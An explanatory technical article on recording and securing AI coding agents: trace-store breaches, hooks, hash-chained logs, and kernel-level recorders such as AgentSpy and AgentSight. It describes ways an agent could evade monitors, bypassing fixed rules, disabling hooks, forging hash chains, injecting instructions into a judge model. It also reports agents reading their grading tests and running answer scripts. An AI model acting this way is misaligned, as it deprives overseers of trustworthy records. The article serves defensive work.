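Chainstack's breach began on 26 October 2026, when an attacker entered its development environment through a copy of Grafana, a program that displays monitoring data as charts and dashboards. According to The Block, the company had installed the copy there for testing. Anyone on the internet could reach it, and its administrator account still had the default credentials.

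The attacker, who used an AI agent framework called ARTEX, then obtained machine credentials (passwords or keys that programs use to connect to each other) and reached parts of the production environment on 29 October. Chainstack detected the intrusion and cut off access on 31 October. The intrusion exposed customers' names, email addresses and password hashes. Chainstack told customers to replace the credentials for their blockchain servers.

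The breach is relevant because a self-hosted trace store is similar software that a team might set up just as casually, although none of the reported data came from an AI agent's traces. Dashboards often hold credentials for the databases they read, but The Block didn't report where this attacker found the machine credentials. A trace store can also hold credentials in the traces themselves, like the database password in the web shop repair.

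Test systems seem especially vulnerable. Chainstack's Grafana was a test installation, and LiteLLM's Agent Platform was experimental. METR also lost a key in a separate incident that began on a researcher's personal cloud machine. People often set up such systems quickly and plan to secure them later, so the default settings matter a lot.

### Safer settings for a trace server

Arize Phoenix, an open-source trace store that teams can run themselves, tightened its defaults in version 21.0.0, released on 30 October 2026. Agent Security Index's *Agent audit & observability* (2026), a directory of such tools, describes three changes:

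- Phoenix accepts connections only from its own machine unless the owner chooses otherwise.
- It turns on authentication if the owner opens it to other machines.
- It makes the owner change the default administrator password before the first login.

The first change is to make the program listen only on `127.0.0.1`, the address a computer uses for itself, so that other machines cannot connect to it. This is called binding. For a single developer on one laptop, it is enough to block access from the internet, but not from an agent running on the same laptop.

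Docker complicates this because `127.0.0.1` inside a container refers to the container, not the host machine. The program usually has to listen on other addresses to be reachable from outside the container, which is presumably why Phoenix's Docker image always requires authentication. The owner can still limit access to the host machine by publishing the port as `127.0.0.1:6006:6006`. Publishing it as `6006:6006` normally allows connections from other machines too.

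An owner can also expose Phoenix by putting a web server in front of it to give it a public address. Phoenix may still listen only on the local address while the web server passes it requests from the internet. In that case, the owner should turn on authentication by hand.

A team that collects traces from many laptops cannot limit the server to connections from its own machine, but it can put the server on a private network and require a login. Keeping the address secret offers little protection. METR suspected that the attacker who stole its key had found the researcher's machine by searching public lists of newly issued web certificates for names related to language models and agents. A trace server with an obvious name and a new certificate could be found the same way.

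#### Logins that actually keep people out

Authentication can also fail unnoticed, as it did before METR's key was stolen. The researcher had put the machine behind a Google login, but a flaw disabled the login for several days. The design was "fail-open", meaning that it let everyone in when the login check broke. The attacker got an agent on the machine to reveal a model provider's key, then used about $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks. A system that refuses everyone when its login check breaks is inconvenient, but the owner finds out quickly. A simple test, repeated after every update, is to open the server's address from outside the company without logging in.

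Changing the default password would have blocked the route Chainstack's attacker used, but it would not have helped LiteLLM, where the attacker had the real master key. LiteLLM lists "master key enforcement" among the changes in version 1.104.0 of its gateway, released on 3 October, but requiring a key does not stop someone using a copy that is already public. If LiteLLM had allowed connections to the Agent Platform only from its own network, the attacker would also have needed a way into that network.

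Requiring a login also protects traces only if the software properly enforces each user's permissions. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes two flaws that Check Point found in LiteLLM. One let any user, even one with read-only access, take over the gateway. The other let any user redirect the gateway's requests to another server and capture the provider keys. LiteLLM fixed both in version 1.83.9, but those hosting it themselves had to install the update, as with LangSmith's patch.

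#### Storing less text, for less time

The safest way to protect response bodies is not to store them on the server. In LiteLLM's gateway, the `store_prompts_in_spend_logs` setting controls whether prompts go into the spending logs. Version 1.81.6 added a way to change it while the gateway is running. The setting's name refers only to prompts, so an owner should send a test message through the gateway with the setting off and check that neither the request nor the reply appears in the log. The gateway may also export traces to another system that has its own content settings.

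Masking secrets before storage is an alternative to not recording the text, but it requires more code, which can fail. In September 2026, LiteLLM reported an outage caused partly by a change that passed its records of failed model calls through a credential-masking function. Each retry roughly doubled the size of the record. When a provider kept failing and the gateway also lost contact with Redis, a data store it uses, one customer's servers repeatedly ran out of memory.

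An owner who needs the text as evidence of what an agent tried to do can keep it briefly and let only a few people read it.

If a server keeps text for 30 days, someone who breaks in once can read 30 days of sessions. Someone who stays for 11 days, the time between the break-in at LiteLLM and the malicious release, can read 41 days' worth. With seven-day retention, that total falls to 18 days. Short retention does not protect a token that still works, because an attacker needs only one recent copy of it.

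Deleting everything after a week would also make an intrusion harder to investigate. Records from 10 October would have been gone by the time LiteLLM's malicious release appeared on 21 October. Owners can avoid this by keeping login and access records much longer than trace text. They should store those records on another system, where an intruder who controls the trace server cannot delete them.

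## Recorders that keep everything on the developer's machine

A developer who doesn't want to secure a trace server can keep the record on the laptop where the agent runs. Coding agents already save session records there. According to Uber's *ADR Sensor*, a library that collects these records for security monitoring, Claude Code stores its sessions under `~/.claude/projects/` and Codex under `~/.codex/sessions/`. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a small database. A local recorder puts events from several agents into one format and checks them against rules. Some recorders also make later changes to the log detectable.

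Agentmetry and Agent Beacon are two open-source examples. Agentmetry's maker calls it a public alpha and released version 0.13.0 on 18 November 2026. Beacon comes from Asymptote Labs, a New York startup that launched it in May. The company says security teams already use its tools in production, but it has not named any customers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Asymptote Labs raises $5.5M to track and control what AI agents do*).

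### Hooks and wrapped tool servers

Both recorders use hooks, the points at which an agent program runs an outside command. According to Elastic, Cursor passes the command a JSON description of the event. For some events, Cursor then uses the command's reply to decide whether the action goes ahead.

AgentReel, which records coding sessions for replay, uses five of Claude Code's hooks, which run at the start and end of a session, when the developer submits a prompt, and before and after each tool call. When the agent in the web shop repair opens the configuration file, the hook before the call receives the file's path, and the hook after it receives the result, which includes the database password. In a session with one prompt and 19 tool calls, the hooks would run 41 times, adding about two seconds if each run took 50 milliseconds.

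Agents can also get tools from MCP servers, which are programs that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools to language models. Often the agent program starts the server on the laptop and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, or "stdio". To record these messages, the user changes the agent's configuration to start the recorder instead of the server. The recorder then starts the real server, logs each message and passes it on.

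Agentmetry records stdio servers wrapped this way. If the shop's agent queried the database through one, the log could include the query and the rows that came back, but not what the server did to get them. A server that the agent reaches over the web must be recorded another way.

Beacon uses OpenTelemetry where it can. According to Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon*, Beacon configures Claude Code and Codex to export to a collector on the same machine, and installs hooks for Cursor. Beacon's collector listens on `127.0.0.1:4317`, the same address as in the Collector configuration shown earlier, so a developer who wants to run both has to change the address of one.

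### What the two recorders store

| | Agentmetry | Agent Beacon |
|---|---|---|
| Source of events | Hooks in nine agent products; wrapped stdio MCP servers | OpenTelemetry, hooks and plugins in more than 20 agent products |
| Local record | A hash-chained file with one JSON entry per line | `~/.beacon/runtime.jsonl`, also one JSON entry per line |
| Flagging | Rules about sequences of events in a session | Rules that users can write in YAML, a plain-text format |
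| Blocking | In the hook, if the user turns it on | In Asymptote's paid platform |
| Forwarding | Off until someone configures it | Off until someone configures it |

Beacon labels each event as observed or inferred. According to Daily Dose of DS's *Your Agent harness needs runtime security*, a tutorial that promotes the tool, the agent program reports observed events directly, while Beacon derives inferred events from weaker evidence, such as a pattern in a log. A rule can use the label to accept a developer's approval only if the agent program reported it, and not if Beacon inferred it.

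Even an observed event is only as reliable as the agent program that reports it. Beacon doesn't monitor the operating system's kernel or processes, an approach covered in the next section. If the agent starts a script that opens ten files, Beacon may record one command and none of the files.

By default, Beacon records full telemetry, including prompts, command output and the text of edits. Its other modes omit this text or redact it first. A developer who installs Beacon to avoid sending traces anywhere may therefore create another readable copy of the database password, in addition to the one in the agent's own session files. Agentmetry's page doesn't list which text its entries include, so planting an invented password is a sensible test for it too.

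For Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Beacon needs a receiver that Anthropic can reach over the public internet, so that part of the record leaves the laptop before Beacon gets it. Agent Security Index also lists hosted versions of Beacon and says the project now leads with a "memory layer", which turns past sessions into reusable knowledge. This makes the log more useful, but an agent that can search old sessions might also find passwords in them. An owner who mainly wants an audit record should keep auditing separate from the memory layer.

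### Rules that flag and rules that block

One of Agentmetry's rules flags an agent that reads a credential and then sends data over the network. Either step alone is common, so the rule checks for both in that order. The demonstration replays a session in which an agent reads a private key and uploads something, and it produces one critical finding.

The repair could set off a similar rule even though it is harmless. If the agent reads the configuration file and then logs in to a database on another machine, it has read a credential and used the network. Agentmetry includes recordings of both attacks and harmless sessions, and its benchmark fails if the rules miss an attack or flag a harmless session. The benchmark is good for catching rules that an update has broken, but it doesn't predict how many false alarms a particular team will get, because the maker chose the sessions.

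Whether an agent's action was reasonable often depends on what the developer requested. In *Introducing Beacon*, Asymptote's chief executive, Justin D'Souza, describes an agent asked to update one unit test for a billing system. An ordinary security log shows that someone edited the test, read a file of secrets, changed the production infrastructure's configuration and ran a deployment command. An agent-aware record also includes the request, which called for none of the last three steps, and shows that nobody approved the deployment. D'Souza sells such a recorder, but his argument is sound. The request is therefore the most useful field for judging an agent, but it is part of the content that cautious owners leave out.

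A rule that runs in the hook before a tool call can block the call. According to Endor Labs' *Introducing Agent Governance*, a hook can allow, deny or modify an action, and arguments that could persuade a language model have no effect on a fixed rule. For example, a rule that forbids `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the disk, blocks the command regardless of the agent's reasoning.

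But an agent can get past a fixed rule by doing the same thing another way. It can delete files with a search command that has a delete option, or with a short Python script. The same gap appears in agent-guard, a hook for Claude Code. It stops the file tools from opening anything outside the folders the user allows, but this restriction doesn't cover shell commands. The hook checks those for risky operations, such as reading credentials, and offers a separate mode that uses the operating system to confine a single command.

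Endor Labs, which sells security tools for software development, describes how its hook blocked a package installation. The hook's message included an instruction not to look for a way around the block, and the agent stopped and reported the block. This single case is weak evidence of how an agent determined to continue would behave. The instruction is still worth including, because an agent that treats a refusal as an ordinary error may well try another route.

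Some of the tools can only observe, and users choose to run others that way. Elastic's script for Cursor approves and records every action. Beacon's free tool flags actions, and its paid platform blocks them. Agentmetry can deny a call in the hook, but only after the user sets its tool policy or data-loss rules to block. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) describes an experimental project that applies the rule-based approach of Falco, a security monitor for servers, to agents' tool calls.

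It is reasonable to start by only observing, because a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes, while a mistaken block can stop every developer in the company. If 100 developers each run 20 jobs a day like the repair, their agents make 38,000 tool calls a day, and a rule that wrongly matches one call in 1,000 would block 38 of them. A team can count the false matches for a few weeks before it lets the rule block anything.

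Blocking rules also need a fallback for when the policy can't be read. Endor Labs' hook fetches a copy of the policy at the start of each session and enforces a built-in set of rules if it can't read that copy. Policy changes take effect only when the next session starts, so developers have to restart their agents after an urgent change.

### A hash chain with four entries

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

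In a hash chain, each entry stores a hash that depends on the entry's own text and on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the log of the repair has four entries:

- e₁: the agent ran the test
- e₂: the agent read the configuration file
- e₃: the agent logged in to the database
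- e₄: the agent edited the code

Suppose someone changes e₂ to say that the agent read the project's introduction. A checking program computes H(h₁ ‖ e₂) from the new text and gets a value that differs from the stored h₂. If the person also replaces h₂, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because h₃ was computed from the old h₂. Replacing h₃ as well moves the mismatch to entry 4.

Replacing h₄ removes it altogether. The formula contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can recompute all three hashes in far less than a second, leaving a valid chain with a false second entry.

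Deleting the newest entries is even easier. If the person removes entries 3 and 4, the first two still match and the login is gone. awdit, a small logging package, describes this as the edit someone would want to make just after doing something. Both tricks fail if another machine has a copy of the entry count and the latest hash.

| Change to the log | Check of the file alone | Check against a remote copy of "4 entries" and h₄ |
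|---|---|---|
| Edit e₂ and leave the hashes | Fails at entry 2 | Fails |
| Edit e₂ and replace h₂ | Fails at entry 3 | Fails |
| Edit e₂ and recompute h₂, h₃ and h₄ | Passes | Fails, because h₄ is different |
| Delete entries 3 and 4 | Passes | Fails, because only two entries remain |
| Leave a fifth action out of the log from the start | Passes | Passes |

Rampart's *Audit Trail*, the documentation for a tool that logs agents' tool calls, claims that with a hash chain "no one can edit history without detection". But without a remote copy, someone can edit the history and recompute the chain without being detected. The documentation for Arcaeon Ledger, another logging package, is more careful and lists five things that a chain alone does not prove, beginning with whether recent entries have been deleted.

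The format used by Authensor, which makes the agent security tool SafeClaw, leaves a smaller gap. Each line stores the hash of the whole line before it, so the file contains no hash of the newest line until another follows. Until then, someone could edit the newest line without recomputing anything.

Agentmetry's demonstration ends by editing the log and showing that the check then fails, which is the case in the first row of the table. Its page does not specify whether the tool can store a hash elsewhere, so an owner who needs protection against the other changes in the table may have to set that up separately.

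### Keeping a hash somewhere else

The remedy is to send the latest hash somewhere the agent cannot alter it, which developers call anchoring. SafeClaw's *Hash-Chained Audit Logs for AI Agents* describes an hourly export of the time, the hash and the number of entries. The suggested destinations for waxseal, another package for such logs, are a Git repository, a timestamping service or OpenTimestamps, which records hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain.

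Sending a 32-byte hash every minute takes 1,440 × 32 = 46,080 bytes a day. A message in SafeClaw's format is about 150 bytes, so sending one every minute takes roughly 220 KB a day, plus network headers. For 1,000 laptops, the hashes alone total only 46 MB a day.

Entries are unprotected until the next hash leaves the machine. If the recorder exports a hash every hour, an agent could have almost an hour to rewrite its recent history. Exporting every minute would still leave enough time for a program that can recompute the chain in milliseconds.

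More strictly, the recorder can write an entry before each tool call, send the new hash to the remote server, and let the call proceed only after the server confirms receipt. This would prevent the agent from acting first and erasing the request afterwards. The repair's 19 tool calls would need 608 bytes of hashes. However, every call would have to wait for the network, and the agent could not use its tools offline.

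The laptop's credentials should let it add hashes but not replace or delete them. A Git repository works this way only if its settings block rewriting the history and the developer's account cannot change those settings. The attacker in the LiteLLM incident used an owner's token to turn off this kind of protection. awdit keeps a copy of the latest hash in a second file beside the log, which catches a careless deletion, but someone who can rewrite the log can usually rewrite that file too.

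Who should hold the hash depends on who needs convincing. The shop's own server can hold it if the shop only wants to check on its agent. A customer who distrusts the shop needs a hash that the shop cannot change. According to hark, a tool for recording agent runs, an operator who signs its own chain can discard a run, write another and sign that instead. hark's checking command therefore reports separately whether an outside party holds a copy.

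#### What the hash gives away

A hash reveals none of the text unless someone can guess the entry. Suppose an outsider has two successive hashes, knows one entry was added between them, and suspects that it read "agent opened layoffs.xlsx at 10:42". They can join that text to the first hash, hash the result, and confirm the guess if it matches the second. Tokenshift's *Data contract*, which explains what a tool for recording agents' commands collects, describes one of the tool's hashes as "a correlation defense, not a secrecy defense".

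The recorder can prevent guessing by adding a long random value to each entry and keeping it in the local file. An outsider would have to guess that value as well, which is not feasible. They could still tell roughly when the agent was busy from the timing and number of hashes.

Provenrail's *Verifiable agent observability* describes a service that by default stores a hash of each prompt and response instead of the text. This protects the text if the service is breached. But as with all anchoring, the text cannot be recovered from the hash if the owner's copy is lost.

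A hash also cannot prove that the record was complete or true to begin with. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a package that runs inside the agent and records its tool calls, model calls and approvals in a hash chain. If faulty code inside the agent fails to record a call, the chain preserves a log without that call. Hashes stop arriving when the recorder stops, but also when someone closes the laptop's lid. The owner can tell the two apart by checking the model provider's usage records, because model calls during the gap mean that the agent was running unrecorded.

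### When the agent shares the developer's account

By default, Beacon and Rampart store their logs in the developer's home folder, where an agent running under the developer's account can usually read and change them. The agent may also be able to turn off the hooks by editing its program's settings, which is simpler than forging a hash chain and leaves no false entries to find.

The usual way to protect the log from the agent is to run the recorder under a separate account. A hook started by the agent program still has the developer's permissions, so it should pass each event to a background service that runs under the separate account and writes the log. The agent can then add events, including false ones, but cannot read or change old ones. Rampart lets the user move its log to a system folder such as `/var/lib/rampart/audit`, but this helps only if the agent's account cannot write there.

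An administrator should protect the hook settings too. On Linux, the security company Cato Networks puts its hooks for Cursor in `/etc/cursor/hooks.json`, a file in a system folder that ordinary users normally cannot edit. Agentmetry has a managed policy file that stops developers from changing settings such as whether a rule blocks an action.

On Linux, an administrator can also mark the log as append-only, so ordinary accounts can add lines but not overwrite them. All these measures fail if the agent can obtain administrator rights, which many developers have on their own laptops. The remote hash is then the only check left, and it covers only entries made before the agent gained those rights.

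### Malware and lost laptops

Malware on the laptop can copy a local log as easily as any other file. Arize describes an attack in which a malicious editor extension ran on about 6,000 developers' machines. It stole credentials for npm, Amazon's cloud, GitHub and SSH, along with the configuration files that Claude Code keeps on disk. Another attack that month altered the files that coding tools read at startup, so the malware ran again each time the developer opened the editor. Hook settings are an obvious target for this technique, because they specify which outside commands the agent program runs.

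Arize, which sells monitoring software, doesn't mention stolen session logs in its account. But malware that already searches a home folder for credentials could easily take the logs as well. Local storage therefore still carries a risk of theft, but it divides the traces among many machines. A thief who breaks into one laptop gets one developer's sessions, while a thief on a central server may get everyone's. An attack that reaches 6,000 laptops at once removes much of that benefit.

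Disk encryption protects the log if someone steals a laptop that is switched off, but not against malware that runs while the developer is logged in, because the system decrypts files for any program with permission to read them. To protect against such malware, the recorder can encrypt each entry with a public key and leave the private key on another machine. Neither the malware nor the agent could then read the stored entries. However, the recorder has to apply its rules before it encrypts, and the developer can no longer easily browse old sessions on the laptop.

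Encrypting Beacon's copy of the conversation protects very little if Claude Code also keeps the conversation in plain text in its own session files under `~/.claude/projects/`. An owner has to shorten the retention of those files too, or accept that they contain the password and change it after an incident.

If a laptop is lost or breaks, the history stored on it is lost too. Temporary machines routinely lose their history this way, because a virtual machine that runs one job may exist for only ten minutes. In D'Souza's *Agent Visibility Beyond the Endpoint*, the company that built Beacon for laptops describes extending it to such machines and preserving the telemetry after they disappear. To do that, the recorder has to send the telemetry elsewhere before the machine shuts down.

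### Forwarding only part of the record

A recorder on one laptop also cannot detect a pattern that spans many laptops. Suppose a malicious package makes the agent on each of 200 laptops contact the same unfamiliar address once. A local rule that raises an alarm after five contacts would not trigger on any of them, but a central store would hold records of all 200 contacts. The Hugging Face investigation, described later, shows how important combining records can be.

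Selective forwarding is a compromise in which the laptop keeps the full log and sends only some fields, or only the events that match a rule. In this example, forwarding the address, the time and a machine identifier is enough to find the pattern, and the prompts can stay on the laptop. However, the team has to choose the fields in advance and may later need one it left out. If the laptops still have their logs, the team can ask for the missing details.

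The events that Endor Labs' hook sends to the company include the shell command line, which contains the password in the version of the repair where the model writes out a database login. Before an event leaves the machine, Endor Labs masks known credential formats and values whose names suggest they are secret, but it warns that a secret in an unknown format can still get through.

A developer who installs Beacon for personal use is the only intended reader of its record. When an employer installs it and forwards the events, the security team can read what colleagues type to their agents, including questions they might not ask a manager. D'Souza told Help Net Security that developers need to trust companies to use this visibility responsibly, and that he plans to limit which groups can see the data. Employers can already collect less by using Beacon's modes that leave out prompts.

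### Judging the agent on the laptop

Rules are poorly suited to judgments such as whether an edit repaired the shop's code or removed the check. A language model can evaluate the request and the edit together. Sondera's (2026) hooks for coding agents use fixed rules for shell commands, file operations and web requests, and offer optional model-based classifiers for questions such as how sensitive a piece of data is. Sondera warns that the classifiers are probabilistic, so they will sometimes be wrong.

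The provider of a hosted judging model receives the text being judged. This matters less when the agent's model comes from the same provider, which has already received nearly all of that text. Running the judge on the laptop makes the largest difference when the agent's own model also runs in-house.

The main obstacle is that a large hosted model needs far more memory than a laptop has, so a local judge has to be much smaller. It also has to read long sessions; the last model call in the repair had an input of 40,000 tokens. A smaller model is likely to miss more misconduct, especially when the evidence is spread over several steps, but how much more depends on the models and the kind of misconduct.

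Speed is easier to achieve. Agent Security Index lists Fiddler AI, a monitoring vendor whose small models run inside the customer's environment and check for problems such as prompt injection in under 80 milliseconds. At that speed, checking all 19 of the repair's tool calls would take about a second and a half. The listing includes no accuracy figure, and on 9 November the index's own laboratory results were pending for all 13 tools in the category.

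An owner can measure the difference by giving both judges the same set of recorded sessions, some of which contain planted misconduct. The comparison is fair only if both raise false alarms equally often, since a judge can catch more misconduct just by flagging more sessions. The set should include text meant to influence the judge, such as a request in a code comment that reviewers approve the session. It also has to be fairly large, because with only 20 bad sessions, a score of 18 against 16 could easily be chance. Reliably telling a 90% detection rate from an 80% one takes roughly 200 bad sessions for each judge, or fewer if both review the same sessions and tend to make the same mistakes.

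The two judges can also work together, with the local judge checking every session and sending only the suspicious ones to the hosted judge. Suppose the local judge flags 30 of 1,000 sessions, including 80% of the bad ones, and the hosted judge confirms 95% of those bad sessions (all three figures are invented). The provider receives 30 sessions instead of 1,000, but the pair catches only 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of the bad sessions, because the hosted judge never receives the ones the local judge misses. The owner can lower the local judge's threshold so that it misses fewer, but then more sessions leave the machine.

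A local judge needs the same protection as the local log, because an agent that can edit the judge's instructions or replace its model file can make it return a favourable verdict.

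## Recording from the operating system, outside the agent's process

A hook records that an agent is about to run a script, but not which files the script opens or which servers it contacts. The script has to go through the operating system to do either, so a recorder at that level can capture both. Such a recorder is also harder for the agent to switch off. However, it collects more private data, and its records can still mislead a model that reads them.

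### Three separations

Monitoring works best when the agent cannot alter or stop the recorder. Otherwise the record may lack the very steps that an investigator needs.

The recorder's output should also stay out of the agent's context, so that the agent cannot collect passwords from old traces or learn what gets flagged. Training on monitoring data raises a similar problem. Blocking a command with a hook deliberately gives up some of this separation, because the agent has to receive a refusal.

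A model that monitors an agent by reading its trace should not follow instructions in that trace. A planted comment with instructions for reviewers to approve the session has no effect on a fixed rule, but a language model may follow them, wherever the log is stored.

Most instrumentation is a library loaded into the agent program, so it is only weakly protected against tampering. The library shares the program's memory, files and permissions. A language model only produces text, so it cannot change that memory directly, but the program runs the commands the model writes, usually under the same account. Those commands could edit the library's files, turn off its export or kill the process before it sends its last spans. Even without malicious intent, an agent asked to fix a slow start-up might remove the tracing package because it adds two seconds.

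Such a library also records only the events that the agent program exposes to it. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the library can miss a script that finishes within milliseconds, before the monitoring software checks on it, or a process that detaches from the agent's session and keeps running after its parent has exited.

### How AgentSpy records a run

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs the whole agent in a virtual machine and records its system calls. A program makes these requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system, when it starts another program, opens a file or connects to a server.

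An orchestrator program on the physical host machine reads a description of the task and starts a fresh virtual machine with Firecracker, software for small, fast-starting virtual machines. Inside the virtual machine, an execution manager installs what the task needs, starts recording, runs the agent, stops recording and gathers the logs. The orchestrator then copies the logs to the host, where a separate program analyses them. The agent never receives the results. The analysis uses fixed rules and counts instead of a language model, so it is not vulnerable to prompt injection through text in the logs.

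Protection against tampering is less complete. The recording tools log activity in the virtual machine's kernel, so they run there alongside the agent. An agent that gained administrator rights in the virtual machine could in principle stop the tools or edit the logs before the orchestrator copies them. AgentSpy's rules flag attempts to gain privileges, but sending each event to the host immediately would be safer.

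### What the recordings revealed

The main experiment used SkillsBench, a set of tasks that come with written guidance, helper scripts and tests of the result. Codex attempted 77 of the tasks three times with each of three models: GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash.

AgentSpy counts the commands, files and hosts that each run used. To compare runs *a* and *b*, it turns the counts of each type into proportions *p* and computes

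similarity = Σ min(*p*ₐ, *p*ᵦ) / Σ max(*p*ₐ, *p*ᵦ)

Suppose one run's commands are half tests and half file listings, and another's are half tests, a quarter file listings and a quarter downloads. The runs' similarity is (0.5 + 0.25 + 0) / (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.6. AgentSpy averages this figure over commands, files and hosts.

Sets of runs from one task were more similar than sets that included runs from another task in 92.2% of comparisons. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers always chose the other task whose guidance differed most. The result shows that the recordings can be used to distinguish different tasks, but not to identify a bad run of the same task.

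The comparison with ordinary tests is more useful. For 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test. Two of the researchers read AgentSpy's reports on these and flagged 16 (18%) for activity unrelated to the task and 15 (17%) for reaching the answer without the guidance. In six (7%), all with DeepSeek's model, the agent had read the tests that would grade it, and in two, also with that model, it had run the benchmark's answer script instead of working out the result.

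The results behind the averages differ widely between models. The researchers flagged unrelated activity in 11 of 27 combinations for DeepSeek's model and 2 of 40 for OpenAI's. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, the researchers counted a web search as unrelated when the agent's job was to check whether citations were real.

A second experiment tested whether fixed rules could detect attacks. The researchers took five malicious scripts from Skill-Inject, a benchmark of attacks hidden in skills, and ran each task five times with an instruction to use the script and five times without. They chose an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because such attacks often succeed against it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of these. It raised no alerts in the other 32 runs.

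All four misses involved a script that added a malicious destination to the project's Git settings. AgentSpy allows reading and writing inside the agent's workspace, and the agent never sent anything to the new destination, so no rule matched. In the web shop repair, the agent could likewise delete the line that checks the result without raising an alert.

The 14 detections came from only four scripts, so they are a poor guide to how many attacks the rules would catch in general. The rules raised no false alarms in 32 runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/32, or 9%. At that rate, a company that runs 2,000 agent jobs a day would get almost 190 false alarms a day.

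The researchers ran each of 12 tasks ten times with the recording tools and ten times without, and found no significant slowdown. In eight of the 12 comparisons, the median run was faster with the tools on, which the tools cannot have caused. Run times for the same task varied a lot, with standard deviations between 7% and 85% of the median. Any slowdown is therefore probably too small for a developer to notice, but the test could not measure it.

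### eBPF and text before encryption

Many system-level recorders use eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the Linux kernel. The kernel runs such a program whenever a chosen event occurs, for example when any process opens a file. The kernel checks each program before loading it and, according to Cui and colleagues, rejects the program if it cannot establish that the program will finish, use memory properly and call the kernel's functions correctly. This makes a faulty recorder much less likely to crash the machine, but the kernel does not check what the program is for, so a program that copies everyone's messages can pass.

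*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to record both what a model tells an agent to do and what the machine then does. Some of its probes run in the kernel when a process starts a program, opens a file or connects to a server. Others attach to a library that encrypts web traffic, where they copy outgoing text at `SSL_write` before encryption and incoming text at `SSL_read` after decryption, so AgentSight needs neither a proxy nor any change to the agent.

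An agent that uses a different encryption library, or has its own copy built in, needs probes attached there. Long messages can also exceed a recorder's limits. AgentLoupe, a later tool of the same kind, captures at most about 128 KiB of each piece of traffic. The last model call in the repair, at roughly 160 KB, could lose its end if the program passed it to the library in one piece. AgentLoupe marks incomplete messages, so an observer knows that text is missing.

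AgentSight's developers timed Claude Code on three programming tasks, with three runs per task and setting. The recorder increased running time by 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%, an average of 2.9%. Given how much AgentSpy's timings varied between identical runs, three runs are too few to distinguish a 3% slowdown from chance. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) timed AgentSight again with five runs per task and found slowdowns of 1.7% to 4.5%, so a slowdown of a few percent is now more believable.

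Current tooling is more mature. On 30 October 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) announced version 1.0.0 of OpenTelemetry eBPF Instrumentation (OBI), its first stable release. OBI produces traces and metrics from running programs without changes to their code. According to OpenTelemetry, it recognises calls to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Gemini and several other model services, as well as MCP messages and queries to databases such as PostgreSQL. OBI sends its data to a Collector, so the owner can change who receives it, as with any other OpenTelemetry source.

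OBI's list of features does not include file reads. In the repair, OBI could record the 20 model calls and the agent's database queries, but the owner would need another tool to record that the agent opened the configuration file. OBI also cannot record facts that exist only inside the agent program, such as whether the developer approved an edit. The project promises stability only for telemetry it has marked as stable, so an owner should check the status of the model-call fields before building an alert on them.

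OBI runs only on Linux, generally with kernel 5.8 or later. To use it on a Mac or Windows laptop, a developer would have to run the agent in a Linux virtual machine, which also separates the agent from the rest of the laptop.

### A test run that did more than test

Suppose the agent in the repair has edited the code and reruns the tests with `make test`. The agent's own trace contains one tool call, which took four seconds and succeeded, and the agent reports that it ran the tests. Unknown to the agent, someone has put malicious code in a package that the tests use. A system-level recorder would log something like this:

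| Time since the model's reply | Process | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 4100, the agent program | Receives the reply containing `make test` |
| 40 ms | 4210, started by 4100 | Runs `make test` |
| 300 ms | 4215, started by 4210 | Runs Python |
| 900 ms | 4215 | Opens the configuration file |
| 1,050 ms | 4215 | Connects to an unfamiliar address |
| 4,000 ms | 4210 | Exits successfully |

Zheng and colleagues use three kinds of evidence to link the model's reply to the later events. Following each process's parent leads from 4215 back through 4210 to the agent program. The command started 40 milliseconds after the reply, within AgentSight's time window, which lasts 100 to 500 milliseconds. The words `make test` appear in both the reply and the command the kernel recorded.

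The file read and the connection happened too late to fall within that window, and the reply contained neither the file's path nor the address. Only the chain of parent processes links both events to the agent. An observer can then ask why a test run needed to read that file or open that connection.

This may be innocent, since a legitimate test might read the same file to find the database and then connect to it. The destination is the best clue, because the shop knows its database's address. A log of system calls would show the address but not the data sent there. To recover the data, the recorder would need a probe in whichever encryption library the malicious code used.

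Bühler and colleagues built a similar case in which a script uploads private SSH keys and then does the check the task expects. The agent's log contains a single successful tool call, while the system calls show a program opening a key file and connecting to an outside server.

### When the two records don't join cleanly

Two subagents inside one program can ask for `make test` at nearly the same moment. Both test runs then have the same parent process, the same command and overlapping times, so AgentSight's three kinds of evidence can't show which model reply caused which connection. The agent program could resolve this by passing an identifier to each command, as Claude Code already does for tracing, but the recorder would then be relying on the agent program again.

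Process numbers can also be unreliable, because Linux reuses them after a process exits. A recorder that stores only the number might attribute an unrelated process's file read to an agent that finished an hour earlier. Cui and colleagues avoid this in one version of Agent-Warden by attaching their mark to the kernel's entry for the process, which disappears when the process ends.

Delayed actions are harder to trace. Bao and colleagues describe an attacker who gets an agent to write a script and schedule it to run every hour. The system's scheduler then starts the script, possibly after the agent has exited. AgentSight follows only the agent's process and its descendants, so it never records the script's connection to the attacker. Even if it did record the connection, an hour is far outside its time window.

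AgentLoupe deals with this by giving each new request to the model a label, which passes to the processes that the agent starts and the files they write. A program that later opens a labelled file takes on the label. In the researchers' test, the label followed the script through the scheduler to the network connection, which let them trace the attack back to the original request. In another test, the label linked a command to an instruction planted in an earlier session's `AGENTS.md` file, which contains standing guidance for agents.

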